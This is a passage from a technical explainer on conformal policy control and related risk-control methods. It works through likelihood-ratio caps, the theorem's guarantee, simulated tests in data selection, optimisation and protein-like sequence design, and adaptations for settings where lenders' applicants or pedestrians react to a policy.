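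With α = 0.3 and known risks, the search from the safe end would stop at β = 0.75, even though the risk of πt itself is within the limit. Skipping ahead to a larger cap that passes would earn more reward in this case. But when the risks are only estimates, skipping ahead would bring back the optimiser's curse. The proof of the guarantee also depends on every smaller cap having passed.

### The guarantee

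The main theorem states that the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures the stability of β as the average relative change in the chosen β when one data point replaces another. The relative change is the difference between the two values of β divided by the smaller one. With α = 0.3 and B = 1, the bound is 0.3 + 0.7ε. The theorem doesn't require the loss to change smoothly or monotonically with β, or the model behind πt to be correct.

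The proof again uses a pile of undated slips, one for each calibration action and one for the next action. For a fixed β, the chance that a slip came last is its permutation weight, as in active learning over many rounds. Given the pile, the expected loss of the last action is therefore the weighted average loss of all the slips. An oracle that sees the whole pile can raise β until this average would first exceed α. At the oracle's cap, and at any lower cap that doesn't depend on which slip came last, the expected loss is at most α.

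The laboratory's cap is never higher than the oracle's because the laboratory assumes that the next action has the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight. Giving more weight to the largest possible loss cannot lower the average loss.

But the laboratory's cap does depend on which slip came last, since it calibrates on all the others. If the last slip is an order for D, the calibration data contain one D fewer, so the cap is higher in just those cases where the next action fails. Prinster and colleagues bound this effect by comparing the actual risk with the risk under a single cap for all slips. If a different cap gives a slip more weight, the average rises when the slip's loss is above α and falls when it is below. The size of the effect depends on the distance between the slip's loss and α, which is at most the larger of α and B − α, the first factor in the excess term. The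 second factor, ε, is enough only if a small change in β produces an equally small change in the policy.

### Why capping makes the policy smooth

Suppose the laboratory raises β by 10%. Before renormalising, each action's value stays the same if the cap doesn't affect it, and otherwise rises by at most 10%. The sum ψ therefore also rises by at most 10%. After dividing by ψ, each probability is between 1/1.1 and 1.1 times its old value.

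In the example with four proteins, increasing β from 1.5 to 1.65 raises the probability of D from 27.3% to 29.2%, a relative increase of 7%. The probability of A falls from 18.2% to 17.7%, a relative decrease of less than 3%.

This argument works for any two policies and any number of actions, and it doesn't involve the loss. The smoothness condition here is on the agent's own policy, where the cap enforces it, whereas the condition for the clinic's filter was on the loss, which depends on the answers.

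A more general version of the theorem covers other control parameters. It requires a number K such that multiplying the parameter by c changes every probability by a factor of at most c^K. The cap has K = 1, and less smooth parameters have a larger K. If swapping one data point moves the parameter by 5%, the stability term is 0.05 for K = 1 and 1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63 for K = 10.

### How large is the excess?

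The theorem doesn't give the value of ε, so the user has to assess it. In the example with 100 orders, replacing one order for A with one for D lowers the cap from 1.56 to 1.42, a change of about 10%. Replacing an A with a C changes it by only 2%. For data like these, ε is roughly 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5%. With 1,000 orders, replacing an A with a D moves the cap by only 1%, and the excess shrinks accordingly. But if a few calibration actions hold most of the weight, a single swap can move β much further.

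In generalised conformal risk control, setting a lower target can restore the guarantee at α. Prinster and colleagues note that an analogous correction would work for conformal policy control, but they don't give the details.

Real orders rarely come in exact proportions. If 100 past orders include only five for D, and the others are in proportion, the search continues to β = 3.0 and the true risk is 43%. If they include 15, the search stops at β = 1.0 and the true risk is 20%. Averaged over all sets of 100 orders that π0 could produce, the risk is about 29%, below both α and the bound. But about four sets in ten lead to a policy with a risk above 30%. The guarantee is marginal over calibration data as well as contexts, so a laboratory that calibrates only once may end up with one of these policies.

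Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, protect against such bad luck. They limit the probability of returning a solution that violates the user's constraint, and return nothing if the evidence is too weak. But they can't take an unsafe policy that somebody else trained and make it acceptable, which the cap does with πt.

### Drawing actions from the capped policy

In the example, computing ψ means adding four numbers, but for proteins or text the sum would run over every possible sequence. Step 3 of the algorithm estimates ψ, but the agent doesn't need its value to draw actions, because it can use accept-reject sampling. It draws a proposal from a policy it can sample from, accepts it with a certain probability, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted actions follow the capped policy exactly.

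If the proposals come from πt, the agent accepts each one with probability min(1, β/ρ), where ρ is again the proposal's likelihood ratio. At β = 1.56, it accepts every A, B and C, and 26% of the Ds. The overall acceptance rate is ψ = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.56.

If the proposals come from π0, the agent accepts each one with probability min(1, ρ/β). It accepts every D, 64% of the Cs, 21% of the Bs and 16% of the As. The overall acceptance rate is ψ/β, or 0.36, so the agent needs an average of 2.8 proposals per action, compared with 1.8 from πt. With these acceptance rules, πt is more efficient when β is above 1, and π0 is more efficient when β is below 1.

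Drawing proposals from either policy can be slow if the two differ greatly. Suppose β is 10 and πt puts nearly all its probability on sequences that it makes 10,000 times as likely as π0 does. The agent then accepts only about one in 1,000 proposals from πt, and an even smaller share from π0. Prinster and colleagues also describe drawing proposals from a mixture of both policies, and a variant that compares each proposal only with the current sequence. The variant does not need a bound that holds for every possible action, but its draws depend on one another and their distribution only gradually approaches the capped policy.

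Rejected proposals use computing time but do no harm, because the agent never carries them out. After a rejection, the agent draws again from the same source, and the calculation of the capped policy already includes this step. By contrast, after a phone agent's tap is blocked, the agent may try something that the calibration data don't cover.

### What the laboratory must know

The theorem assumes that π0's true risk is at most α. The method can't make the agent safer than π0, because the smallest cap leads back to that policy. If π0 orders infeasible proteins 35% of the time and α is 0.3, the search will usually fail at once, and the laboratory will keep ordering infeasible proteins 35% of the time. Prinster and colleagues argue that the assumption is weaker than it looks, because any policy with an acceptable risk will do, even one that chooses uniformly at random. Almost any baseline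 meets the assumption if α is high enough, but then the guarantee is of little use.

The agent must also compute the probability of an action under both policies. A language model that writes a sequence one token at a time can do this by multiplying the token probabilities. A Bayesian optimiser that searches for the highest-rated input has no such formula, and estimating the ratio of the two probabilities would void the exact guarantee.

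The policies must overlap, meaning that any action possible under one is possible under the other. If πt never chooses some of π0's actions, the laboratory can mix a little of π0 into it, say 1%. Then no ratio is below 0.01, and a cap of 0.01 restores π0. If πt chooses actions that π0 never would, the cap sets their probability to zero. An action that π0 chooses once in a trillion times technically satisfies the condition, but the agent will hardly ever take it at any moderate β, so what the agent can discover depends on how varied the safe policy is.

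Finally, the mix of contexts and the outcome of a given action in a given context must stay the same. If the laboratory starts designing for a different target, old orders may no longer represent new ones, and it may have to recalibrate. The problem is greater where people respond to the agent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a self-driving car's policy can change the behaviour of nearby pedestrians and drivers, which invalidates guarantees that ignore this reaction.

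### Exact weights and practical ones

The theorem assumes exact permutation weights, which become impossible to compute after a few rounds. The algorithm instead treats all past actions as independent draws from one mixture of the past policies, with each policy's share proportional to the amount of calibration data it produced. The weight of an action is then its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the mixture. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of calibration points.

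In the first round, the calibration data are independent draws from π0, so this formula gives the exact weights. In later rounds, the formula ignores how each policy depended on earlier outcomes, and this kind of error is not always small, as we saw in the example of the florist's three deliveries.

Later rounds do produce data that are more useful for calibration. Suppose the laboratory places 100 orders with the capped policy, and they come out in its proportions, 18 for A, 18 for B, 36 for C and 28 for D. The laboratory keeps πt unchanged and calibrates again on all 200 orders. The search now reaches β = 1.67, compared with 1.63 if all 200 orders had come from π0. The capped policy orders D more often than π0 does, so each order for D and the allowance for the next order need less weight.

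The laboratory can also measure the ratio against the last policy it deployed, rather than against π0, which lets the agent move further from π0 over several rounds. But the smallest cap then leads back to that last policy, whose risk the laboratory has controlled only on average and with approximate weights.

Two other quantities in the algorithm are estimates. The theorem uses the largest weight of any possible action, while the algorithm uses the largest weight among its proposals and may miss a rare action with a higher one. A safe alternative is to use the upper bound that the cap places on the weights. In the first round, no weight can exceed β before the division by ψ. In a later round, no weight can exceed β/s, where s is the share of the calibration data that π0 produced.

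The other estimate is ψ, the normalising constant of the capped policy. The published pseudocode uses a single ψ for each β, but the policy has a separate constant for each context. πt may nearly agree with π0 in one context, making ψ close to 1, and differ sharply in another. A single ψ then gives some calibration actions too much weight and others too little.

The theorem therefore applies most directly to the first deployment and to tasks where the context hardly varies. In other cases, only experiments can show whether the approximate weights keep the risk within the limit.

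## Tests of conformal policy control in data selection, optimisation and sequence design

Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control in three simulated tasks. A learner picked records from a list, an optimiser picked points in a plane, and a language model wrote sequences of 32 symbols. At least two of the tasks ran for many rounds, so they mainly test the approximate weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

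| | Data selection | Bayesian optimisation | Sequence design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | About 1,200 to 26,400 records | Points in a plane | 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, sequences |
| Safe policy | Prefers typical records | Stays near a point in the feasible region | Language model trained on small improvements |
| Optimised policy | Prefers records the model is unsure about | Prefers points with high expected improvement | The same model after further training for higher scores |
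| Loss of 1 | Infeasible record | Infeasible point | Infeasible sequence |
| Limit α | 20% | 40% | Several values |
| Rounds | 10 | Not stated | 20 |

The paper plots most of the results as curves and gives few numbers. It also doesn't report how many times these three tests were repeated, although it reports 25 random splits for the medical test.

### Choosing which records to measure

In the first task, a learner had a few labelled records and chose which others to have labelled so that it could predict a separate test set more accurately. One data set contained 8,192 positions of a robot arm with eight joints, and the learner had to predict how far the end of the arm reached. The others were the 1,503 measurements of wing noise used in earlier conformal tests and 33,005 records, each with 107 variables, from an American survey of medical spending. The test set was a random fifth of each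 data set.

None of these data sets includes a safety constraint, so Prinster and colleagues created one. They ranked the records by their first principal component, a single number that captures the main way the records differ, and made low-ranking records likely to be infeasible. A record at the 30th percentile had a 12% chance of being feasible, one at the median 50%, and one at the 70th percentile 88%. About half the records were therefore infeasible.

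The safe policy favoured records with high values, which were mostly feasible. The optimised policy favoured records with the most uncertain predicted outcomes, which tended to have low values. It made the most uncertain record e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn as the least uncertain one. In each of ten rounds, the learner drew one record from the capped policy, observed its label and feasibility, and added it at random to the training or the calibration data.

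Prinster and colleagues report that the method kept the risk of picking an infeasible record at the 20% limit on all three data sets, while the prediction error fell. This is a demanding test for the calibration step because only about ten of the learner's 48 initial records were for calibration. With ten equally weighted records, the check allows one infeasible record (2/11, or 18%) but not two (3/11, or 27%). Even if all ten are feasible, the next record may weigh at most 2.5 times the average calibration record, so the learner has to stay close to the safe policy at first.

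However, the published settings don't fit the reported result. According to the appendix, the safe policy draws each record with probability proportional to e^z, where z is the record's principal component rescaled to run from 0 to 1. No record is therefore more than about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as any other. With half of the records infeasible, the policy would pick an infeasible one about a third of the time at best. This would break the assumption that the safe policy meets the 20% limit, and the method would usually have kept that policy and exceeded the limit. The actual experiment may have used values that were not rescaled, which could make the preference for typical records much stronger. It would help to check this in the paper's linked code before repeating the test.

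### Searching a plane

The second task was Bayesian optimisation of the Townsend function, a standard test function of two variables, with a region of infeasible points that the optimiser had to discover. The safe policy drew points from a normal distribution centred at (0, −1). Its standard deviation was 0.92 in a search space six units wide, so most of the points were feasible but some way from the best one.

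The optimised policy came from a constrained Bayesian optimisation method that Tian and colleagues published in 2024. It models the objective with a Gaussian process and the constraint with a classifier. Prinster and colleagues made it draw points at random, with a temperature that sets how strongly it favours points with high expected improvement. In the usual form of such sampling, a point with twice the expected improvement of another is 1.4 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 2, twice as likely at 1, and about 1,000 times as likely at 0.1. Prinster and colleagues ran the optimiser at these three temperatures, with and without the cap.

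With the cap, the rate of infeasible points stayed well below the 40% limit at every temperature. The uncapped optimiser's rate was much higher than 40%, and lowering the temperature seemed to reduce it slightly in the early rounds, but not enough to meet the limit. The capped optimiser found points that were about as good as the uncapped optimiser's, or slightly better.

The comparison shows that users can't rely on the temperature to limit risk, just as they can't rely on the penalties in older methods. Comparing the method with a hand-set cap on the likelihood ratio would have been more informative. Almost any tight cap around a mostly feasible starting region will keep violations low, so a violation rate well below 40% at a single value of α doesn't show how much the calibration contributes. Such a low rate also means that the optimiser left part of its permitted risk unused.

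### Writing sequences with a language model

In the third task, the actions were sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. They stood in for proteins, and an Ehrlich function scored them. Chen, Stanton and colleagues introduced these artificial functions in 2025 as tests for sequence design. Each function contains hidden patterns, in this case four patterns of four symbols at fixed distances from one another. The function rates how much of each pattern a sequence contains and multiplies the four results to give a score of up to 1, so a poor match with one pattern lowers the whole score.

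Certain symbols may never follow certain others, and a single forbidden pair makes a sequence infeasible. Each sequence has 31 neighbouring pairs, so if a model gets each pair right with probability 95%, independently of the others, only 0.95³¹, or about 20%, of its sequences are feasible.

To create a safe policy, Prinster and colleagues began with one feasible sequence and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates sequences and keeps the better ones. Ten rounds produced about 100,000 scored sequences. They searched these for pairs in which the second sequence scored higher than the first and differed from it by at most nine edits. They then trained Pythia 14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, to turn the first sequence of each pair into the second. The resulting policy takes a sequence as context and proposes a variation on it.

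In later rounds, Prinster and colleagues improved this policy with direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse one. They chose it as a hard case for risk control because Chen and colleagues had found that it often leads to infeasible sequences. After each round of training, conformal policy control capped the new policy before it proposed any sequences.

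Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose to nearly 80%. Prinster and colleagues report that they could control this share with the cap by changing α, the limit set by the user, while the average score still improved over the rounds. This is stronger evidence for the calibration than the Townsend test, because the share of infeasible proposals changed with the user's limit. It also shows that the method can work when there are far too many actions to list.

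The theorem assumes that the mix of contexts stays the same, but the starting sequences, which are the contexts here, changed as the search went on. The safe policy used 20 starting sequences, chosen for variety from the genetic algorithm's best results. Each later policy used ten, made up of two from the original 20 and the eight highest-scoring sequences in the training data so far. The pseudocode evaluates each policy on its own starting sequences, which might correct for the change, since a sequence's feasibility doesn't depend on which sequence it started from. But the derivation of the weights in the appendix assumes a fixed mix. The good results are therefore evidence of how the algorithm performs on this task and don't follow from the theorem.

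Obtaining the safe policy required a genetic algorithm search that scored 100,000 sequences. A protein laboratory that can measure only a few hundred could not do this. The reported violation rates also exclude any infeasible sequences that the search produced. A laboratory with records of earlier work, or with a model of natural proteins, might not need such a search.

### Can a limit on risk improve the search?

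Prinster and colleagues claim in their abstract that safe exploration "can also improve performance", and each of the three tests provides some support. In data selection, the learner with a safety cap sometimes had a lower prediction error than the one without. The capped optimiser did as well as the uncapped one, or slightly better, on the Townsend function. In the sequence task, policies with α above 0.6 slightly outperformed the uncontrolled policy. Prinster and colleagues suggest that the cap helped because the agent wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible actions.

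The arithmetic makes this plausible for the sequence task. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 sequences. If 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals are infeasible, the laboratory learns 200 scores, and if the capped policy lowers that to 60%, it learns 400. The capped policy stays closer to the safe one, so a smaller share of its feasible proposals probably improve on the best sequence so far. If 5% of the uncontrolled policy's feasible proposals are improvements, it finds ten, and the capped policy finds more if its own rate is above 2.5%. A much stricter limit could produce 900 feasible sequences, but they might be so similar to the old ones that hardly any are improvements, which would explain why a fairly loose limit worked best.

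"Moderate" control in this task still allows more than six in ten proposals to fail. That can be acceptable when a failure only wastes a laboratory test, but not when it injures somebody. The gain from control depends on how badly the uncontrolled policy performs. Prinster and colleagues picked a training method known for infeasible output, so there were unusually many infeasible sequences for the cap to remove. The cap would add little to an optimiser that already produced 90% feasible sequences.

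The experiments can't establish what caused the gain, because the cap changes several things at once. It also keeps the policy from drifting far from its original training data, which alone can steady a model that learns from its own output, even if every sequence is feasible. Infeasible proposals may still have some use, because if the training pairs include them as the worse option, the model learns which sequences to avoid.

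Chance may also explain the difference. Prinster and colleagues tried several values of α and describe the advantage of the better ones as slight. Because of the optimiser's curse, the best of several similar curves will often beat a single comparison curve by luck. Without knowing the number of repetitions, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to luck.

The design of the data-selection task favours the capped learner. According to the appendix, infeasible records had noisier labels than feasible ones, so a learner that avoided them received better training data. The size of this advantage is unclear, because the listed "infeasible noise scale" of 1.1 could either multiply the noise level of 0.05, making infeasible labels only 10% noisier, or replace it, making them 22 times as noisy.

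The model may also have contributed. Its Gaussian process used a kernel that can represent only linear relationships, although the appendix describes the robot-arm task as highly non-linear. Such a model is usually least certain about extreme records, and fitting it mainly to those can worsen its predictions for ordinary records, which make up most of the test set. A learner that gave less weight to uncertainty when choosing records might then have achieved the same gain without any safety constraint.

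More comparisons could separate these explanations, and they would be easy to run because a computer can readily check whether an artificial sequence is feasible. One comparison could let the uncontrolled policy redraw every infeasible proposal before using up an evaluation. If it then matched the capped policy, wasted evaluations would explain the difference. Another could use a fixed cap, chosen without calibration, to measure the benefit of staying close to the safe policy. For data selection, it would be enough to give all records the same label noise and run the uncapped learner with several degrees of preference for uncertain records. α would have to be fixed before the final runs.

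### Evidence from outside the original team

All three constraints were artificial. The rule for records came from a statistical summary of the data, and the rule for sequences came from a list of forbidden pairs. Whether a cell can produce a real protein depends on much more than neighbouring amino acids, and laboratory measurements of this contain errors. The method doesn't need a model of the constraint, so a more complicated constraint shouldn't affect the guarantee as long as the recorded losses are correct. It could affect how much reward is available near the safe policy, but the test results can't be used to predict this for real proteins.

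The language model was also tiny by current standards, and its sequences were much shorter than most proteins or chatbot answers. The reported test used only one configuration of the Ehrlich functions. Stanton and Cho, who helped to develop conformal policy control, also co-wrote the paper that introduced those functions. The method, the benchmark and the results therefore all come from overlapping groups, though that doesn't make the benchmark unsuitable.

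The paper is on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. A brief search found no independent replication, though one may exist. The only later work it found was *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which includes conformal policy control in a table of methods that limit probability ratios. Most of the others, such as proximal policy optimisation, clip these ratios to keep training updates within bounds, while conformal policy control is listed as the one aimed at safety losses during deployment. The table classifies the methods by what they are meant to control, not by how well they perform.

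## Pedestrians and applicants: when people respond to the policy

In the tests of conformal policy control, a fixed rule determined which actions were feasible, regardless of the agent's policy. But people can respond to the policy. Pedestrians learn how a delivery robot behaves and walk differently around it, and loan applicants find out what a scoring rule rewards. The agent's old records may then no longer show what its actions will lead to, even if the change in its policy is known exactly.

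### Correct weights, wrong risk

Suppose a delivery robot shares a narrow gate with pedestrians. Under its old policy, it goes first in 20% of encounters and waits in 80%. Its log shows a near miss in 5% of the encounters where it went first and in 1% of those where it waited. A new policy would go first 80% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for going first and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for waiting, so the weighted estimate of the new policy's risk is

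0.2 × 4 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1% = 4.2%.

The new policy looks acceptable under a 5% limit. But once regular users of the gate learn that the robot hardly ever waits, some start rushing through ahead of it, and the near-miss rate when the robot goes first doubles to 10%. The actual risk is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%.

The weights correctly describe how the robot's actions have changed. A correct estimate would also have to double the weight of each near miss that occurred when the robot went first, because going first is now twice as likely to cause one, and the old log doesn't contain this information. A longer log only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The reaction could also have lowered the risk, to 2.6%, if people had kept clear of the robot and the near-miss rate when it went first had fallen to 3%.

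Some reactions cause no problem. If a pedestrian steps back because the robot is moving towards her, the log already includes this as part of what happens when the robot goes first. But the log doesn't show how people behave once they expect the new policy. Loan applicants may change what they put on their applications before the lender takes any action, which breaks conformal policy control's assumption that the mix of contexts stays the same.

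Online conformal methods don't require a model of such reactions, but they limit only the long-run average loss. Two methods from 2025 are designed to keep each new policy's loss within the limit from its first use. Both require a bound on how strongly people can react.

### Raising a cutoff in small steps

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues pioneered the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, which they called performative prediction. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends risk control to this setting, for a decision-maker who adjusts a single threshold.

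For example, a lender scores each applicant's risk of default from 0 to 100. It automatically approves everyone who scores at or below a cutoff and refers the rest to its staff. The loss is the share of all applicants who are approved automatically and then default, and the limit is 30%. At first the cutoff is 0 and the staff review everyone. The outcomes show that a cutoff of c would have given a loss of 0.5c% among these applicants. The lender adds 5 percentage points for sampling error, so the highest cutoff that meets the limit is 50, where the total is 25% + 5% = 30%.

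Now suppose applicants learn to lower their scores without becoming more likely to repay, so each point on the cutoff adds another 0.4 percentage points to the loss. At a cutoff of 50, the actual loss is 25 + 20 = 45%.

Li and colleagues' method avoids this by charging for each change in the cutoff. A new cutoff passes only if

measured loss + allowance for sampling error + g × (new cutoff − current cutoff) ≤ α,

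where the guard g must be at least as large as the true strength of the reaction. With g = 1.5, the first check is 0.5c + 5 + 1.5c ≤ 30, which gives a cutoff of 12.5. The lender then collects new data. These already reflect the reaction to the cutoff of 12.5, so it only has to guard against the reaction to the next increase.

| Round | Cutoff during data collection | New cutoff | Actual loss at the new cutoff |
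|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.5 | 11.3% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 20.8% |
| 4 | 23.2 | 25.2 | 22.7% |

The cutoff would eventually approach 27.8, with a loss of 25%. The remaining 5 points are the allowance for sampling error. In practice, the method stops once the steps fall below a minimum size.

The formal assumption is that changing the deployed threshold by some amount moves the distribution of losses by at most γ times that amount. The movement is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must also be monotone and continuous in the threshold, and the strictest threshold must have zero loss. If g is at least γ, then with a chosen probability every threshold the method deploys has a true risk of at most α, and the risk of the last one is within a chosen margin of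 α. This probability covers all the deployments together because the method divides the permitted chance of error among the rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public set of about 150,000 credit records, using a sample in which nearly half the borrowers had fallen seriously behind on their payments. They set the limit at 30% and the confidence at 90%, with 2,000 applicants per round. In the simulated reaction, every applicant who could get approved by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, did so. The paper's printed formula for the loss swaps approvals and referrals, but its theorem and its description of the threshold fit the loss as defined above.

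Knowing the simulated reaction, they calculated that γ was at most 1.38. Guards above this level kept the risk within the limit, as the theorem predicts. A guard of 1 also produced almost no failures, and the failure rate rose above 10% only when the guard was lowered to between 0.5 and 0.2. Using the calculated γ as the guard was therefore much more cautious than necessary in this test, and it keeps the lender at low cutoffs for extra rounds.

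In a second test, the limit applied to the average of the worst 10% of losses. This requires a guard ten times as large as γ, because a reaction concentrated among the worst cases has ten times as much effect on their average as on the overall average. With 10,000 applicants per round, the runs again ended within the limits.

Two conditions that held in the simulation may fail for a real lender. The check requires data on whether applicants above the current cutoff would repay, but if the lender's staff turn them down, it never finds out. The theory also assumes that the population's behaviour depends only on the current cutoff. If applicants take a year to learn how to lower their scores, data from the first month will understate the reaction, and the lender will raise the cutoff too soon.

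### Shrinking the distance to pedestrians

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply a similar idea to a car among pedestrians. The car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans a route that keeps a minimum distance from a tube of radius r around that path. A narrower tube allows a more direct route, but the new route may make the pedestrian deviate further from the prediction.

Likelihood ratios can't solve this, even if pedestrians react only to the car's visible movements. Each policy here is one fixed sequence of steering and speed commands, so a new sequence has probability zero under the old policy. The method instead assumes a known limit on the ratio of the change in the pedestrian's path to the change in the car's commands, so a small change in the commands can change the path only slightly. It then works in episodes.

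1. Start with a radius known to be safe, and plan a route.
2. Drive this route many times and record the largest prediction error in each run.
3. Compute a conformal quantile q of these errors.
4. Set the new radius to q plus the furthest that pedestrians could move in response to the change of route, plan a new route with it, and repeat.

Step 4 is circular, because the new route depends on the new radius. The planner can search for a radius that satisfies the condition, or it can use a second limit, on how much the route changes when the radius changes. Multiplying the two limits gives a number κ, and the condition becomes

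r_new = q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.

If q is below the old radius, the next radius is (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ). In a drone simulation, the starting radius was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

The added margin comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which protects a prediction set against any disturbance up to a given size. Because the margin covers every reaction up to that size, the prediction set remains valid even though the planner used the calibration data to choose the new route.

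The method guarantees, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration runs, that the next route is safe with probability at least 1−α. To do this, it calibrates for a lower miss rate than α. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, it aims for 6.1% with 1,000 runs and 1.3% with 200. The guarantee holds only if the limits on people's reactions are correct and the planner can find a route outside the tube. The formula for the new radius requires κ below 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third.

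This method allows a chance δ of a bad calibration in each episode, whereas Li and colleagues' method divides δ among the episodes. With δ = 5%, these chances add up to 100% after 20 episodes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 routes meet the safety target.

In the car simulation, the radius settled near 0.78, and tube coverage and the rate of safe runs both stayed at or above 90%. When the planner recalibrated after each episode but left out the margin for people's reactions, tube coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes before recovering. Calibrating only once, without the car's influence on the pedestrian, gave a radius of about 0.54 and also left coverage near zero. The simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car, so it could leave the tube while keeping its distance, and near-zero coverage therefore does not mean that nearly every run ended in a collision.

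In the drone test, one drone flew among five others. The radius shrank to about 1 metre by the fifth episode, although κ = 0.6 was outside the range where the theory guarantees convergence. Tube coverage stayed above 90%, but all runs were safe under every method, including those without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones having learned to avoid collisions. The test therefore shows the method can reduce an overly large radius, but not that the margin prevented accidents. The method also used the largest of the five drones' separate quantiles, which doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for all five together. If each drone has a 10% chance of leaving its tube, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 50%.

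### How much coverage an unknown change can cost

Sometimes nobody knows how people will react. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives a bound on the loss of coverage that holds for any change in the data. The user gives each calibration point i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case a weight of 1. The loss of coverage is then at most

(w_1 d_1 + ... + w_n d_n) / (1 + w_1 + ... + w_n),

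where d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when point i and the new case swap places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent data, d_i is at most 2v − v², where v is the distance between the distributions of point i and the new case.

Suppose the florist has 99 calibration deliveries, 49 from before the council laid speed humps and 50 from after. If v = 0.2 for the old deliveries, each has a d_i of at most 0.36. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 49 × 0.36/100, or 17.6 percentage points, so if she aims for 80% coverage, she is guaranteed only about 62%. If she gives each old delivery a weight of 0.1, the maximum loss falls to 3.2 points.

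Unlike likelihood ratios, which correct for a known shift, these weights reduce the influence of records that the user considers out of date. If nothing has changed, they keep the full guarantee. They help little on the first day of a new policy, when every record predates people's reaction to it. Lowering all the weights together then reduces the bound only by giving the new case a larger share of the total weight, and lowering them far enough makes the prediction set infinite.

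A tighter version of the bound compares only the distributions of the prediction errors, so coverage doesn't suffer if pedestrians change in ways that don't affect how well the model predicts their paths. To calculate either version, the user has to know the distances between the distributions, and can't learn from old records how far tomorrow's behaviour will be from today's.

### An alarm for changes the weights don't explain

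Once the new policy is running, an agent can check whether its weights still account for the data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this with weighted conformal p-values, each of which is the share of the total weight that belongs to scores at least as large as the new one. If the weights describe the shift correctly, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as ordinary conformal p-values are when the data are exchangeable. Unexpectedly large errors produce too many small p-values.

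The alarm tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. If she bets on small values, each p-value p multiplies her money by 1.5 − p. Her money would grow a hundredfold after 13 p-values of 0.05 in a row, or after 26 of 0.3. The actual method spreads her money over betting on small values, betting on large values and not betting. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the chance that her money ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm set to go off at a hundredfold gain therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitoring lasts. For the weighted p-values, this guarantee also requires an assumption called bag sufficiency, which early versions of the paper left out by mistake.

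*WATCH* also runs an ordinary test on the inputs alone and starts to adapt its weights when this test detects a shift. In an artificial example about sepsis, a life-threatening infection, a hospital began to see more young adults, whom the original data represented well. The weights adapted and the method raised no alarm. A shift to much older patients caused an alarm because the data contained too few similar cases. A new microbe that was severe in children caused an alarm without any shift in the patients' ages, which pointed to a change in the outcome for a given input.

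The weights could account for the gate robot's own change of policy, so an alarm would suggest that something else had changed. It wouldn't show that people were reacting to the robot, since a new school timetable could have the same effect. In the lender's case, applicants who alter their applications change the inputs, so the method might attribute the problem to a different group of applicants. Because evidence takes time to accumulate, an alarm can prompt the operators to return to the safe policy only after some of the extra near misses or defaults have occurred.

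### Learning how strongly people react

Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is usually unknown and suggest choosing the guard from knowledge of the field. The lender can also learn from its earlier steps. Suppose it collects data from 2,000 applicants at a cutoff of 12.5 and another 2,000 at 19.4, then calculates the loss that a cutoff of 20 would have had on each set. In the example above, the losses are 15% and 17.75%. Dividing the difference of 2.75 points by the change in cutoff of about 6.9 gives the true reaction strength of 0.4.

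With real data, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.17, so values from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 would be plausible. Halving the step would double the standard error, so the small steps that keep the lender safe also make the reaction hard to measure. Even a precise estimate describes only the range of cutoffs already tried. Applicants may hardly react until somebody publishes a guide to beating the score, and then react suddenly.

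For the car, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a limit from the equations of motion, but it grows exponentially with the length of the route. In their simulation, if the car and pedestrian keep at least the minimum separation, the formula allows the pedestrian's path to move by about 190 units of distance when the car's speed changes by one unit, but the simulated reaction can't move the pedestrian more than 5 units over the whole run. The researchers suggest estimating the limit instead, by trying a range of radii and using the steepest change observed. Under some conditions this gives a valid limit with a chosen probability, and its chance of error adds to δ. But trying the smaller radii on real pedestrians means driving the bolder routes before anyone knows they are safe.

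A simulator avoids that danger, but the guarantee then depends on how well the simulated people resemble real ones. A small pilot uses real people but may miss reactions that depend on familiarity. Pedestrians who meet the robot once a month have little reason to learn how it moves, and few applicants will study a scoring rule that one branch uses for a few weeks. Physical limits are more dependable where they exist. A person who can run at most 8 metres a second can't be more than 16 metres from where they started after two seconds, whatever the car does. Such a limit can be used to set the safe starting radius, but there is no comparable limit on how fast loan applications can change.

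## How the methods compare as the set of possible actions grows

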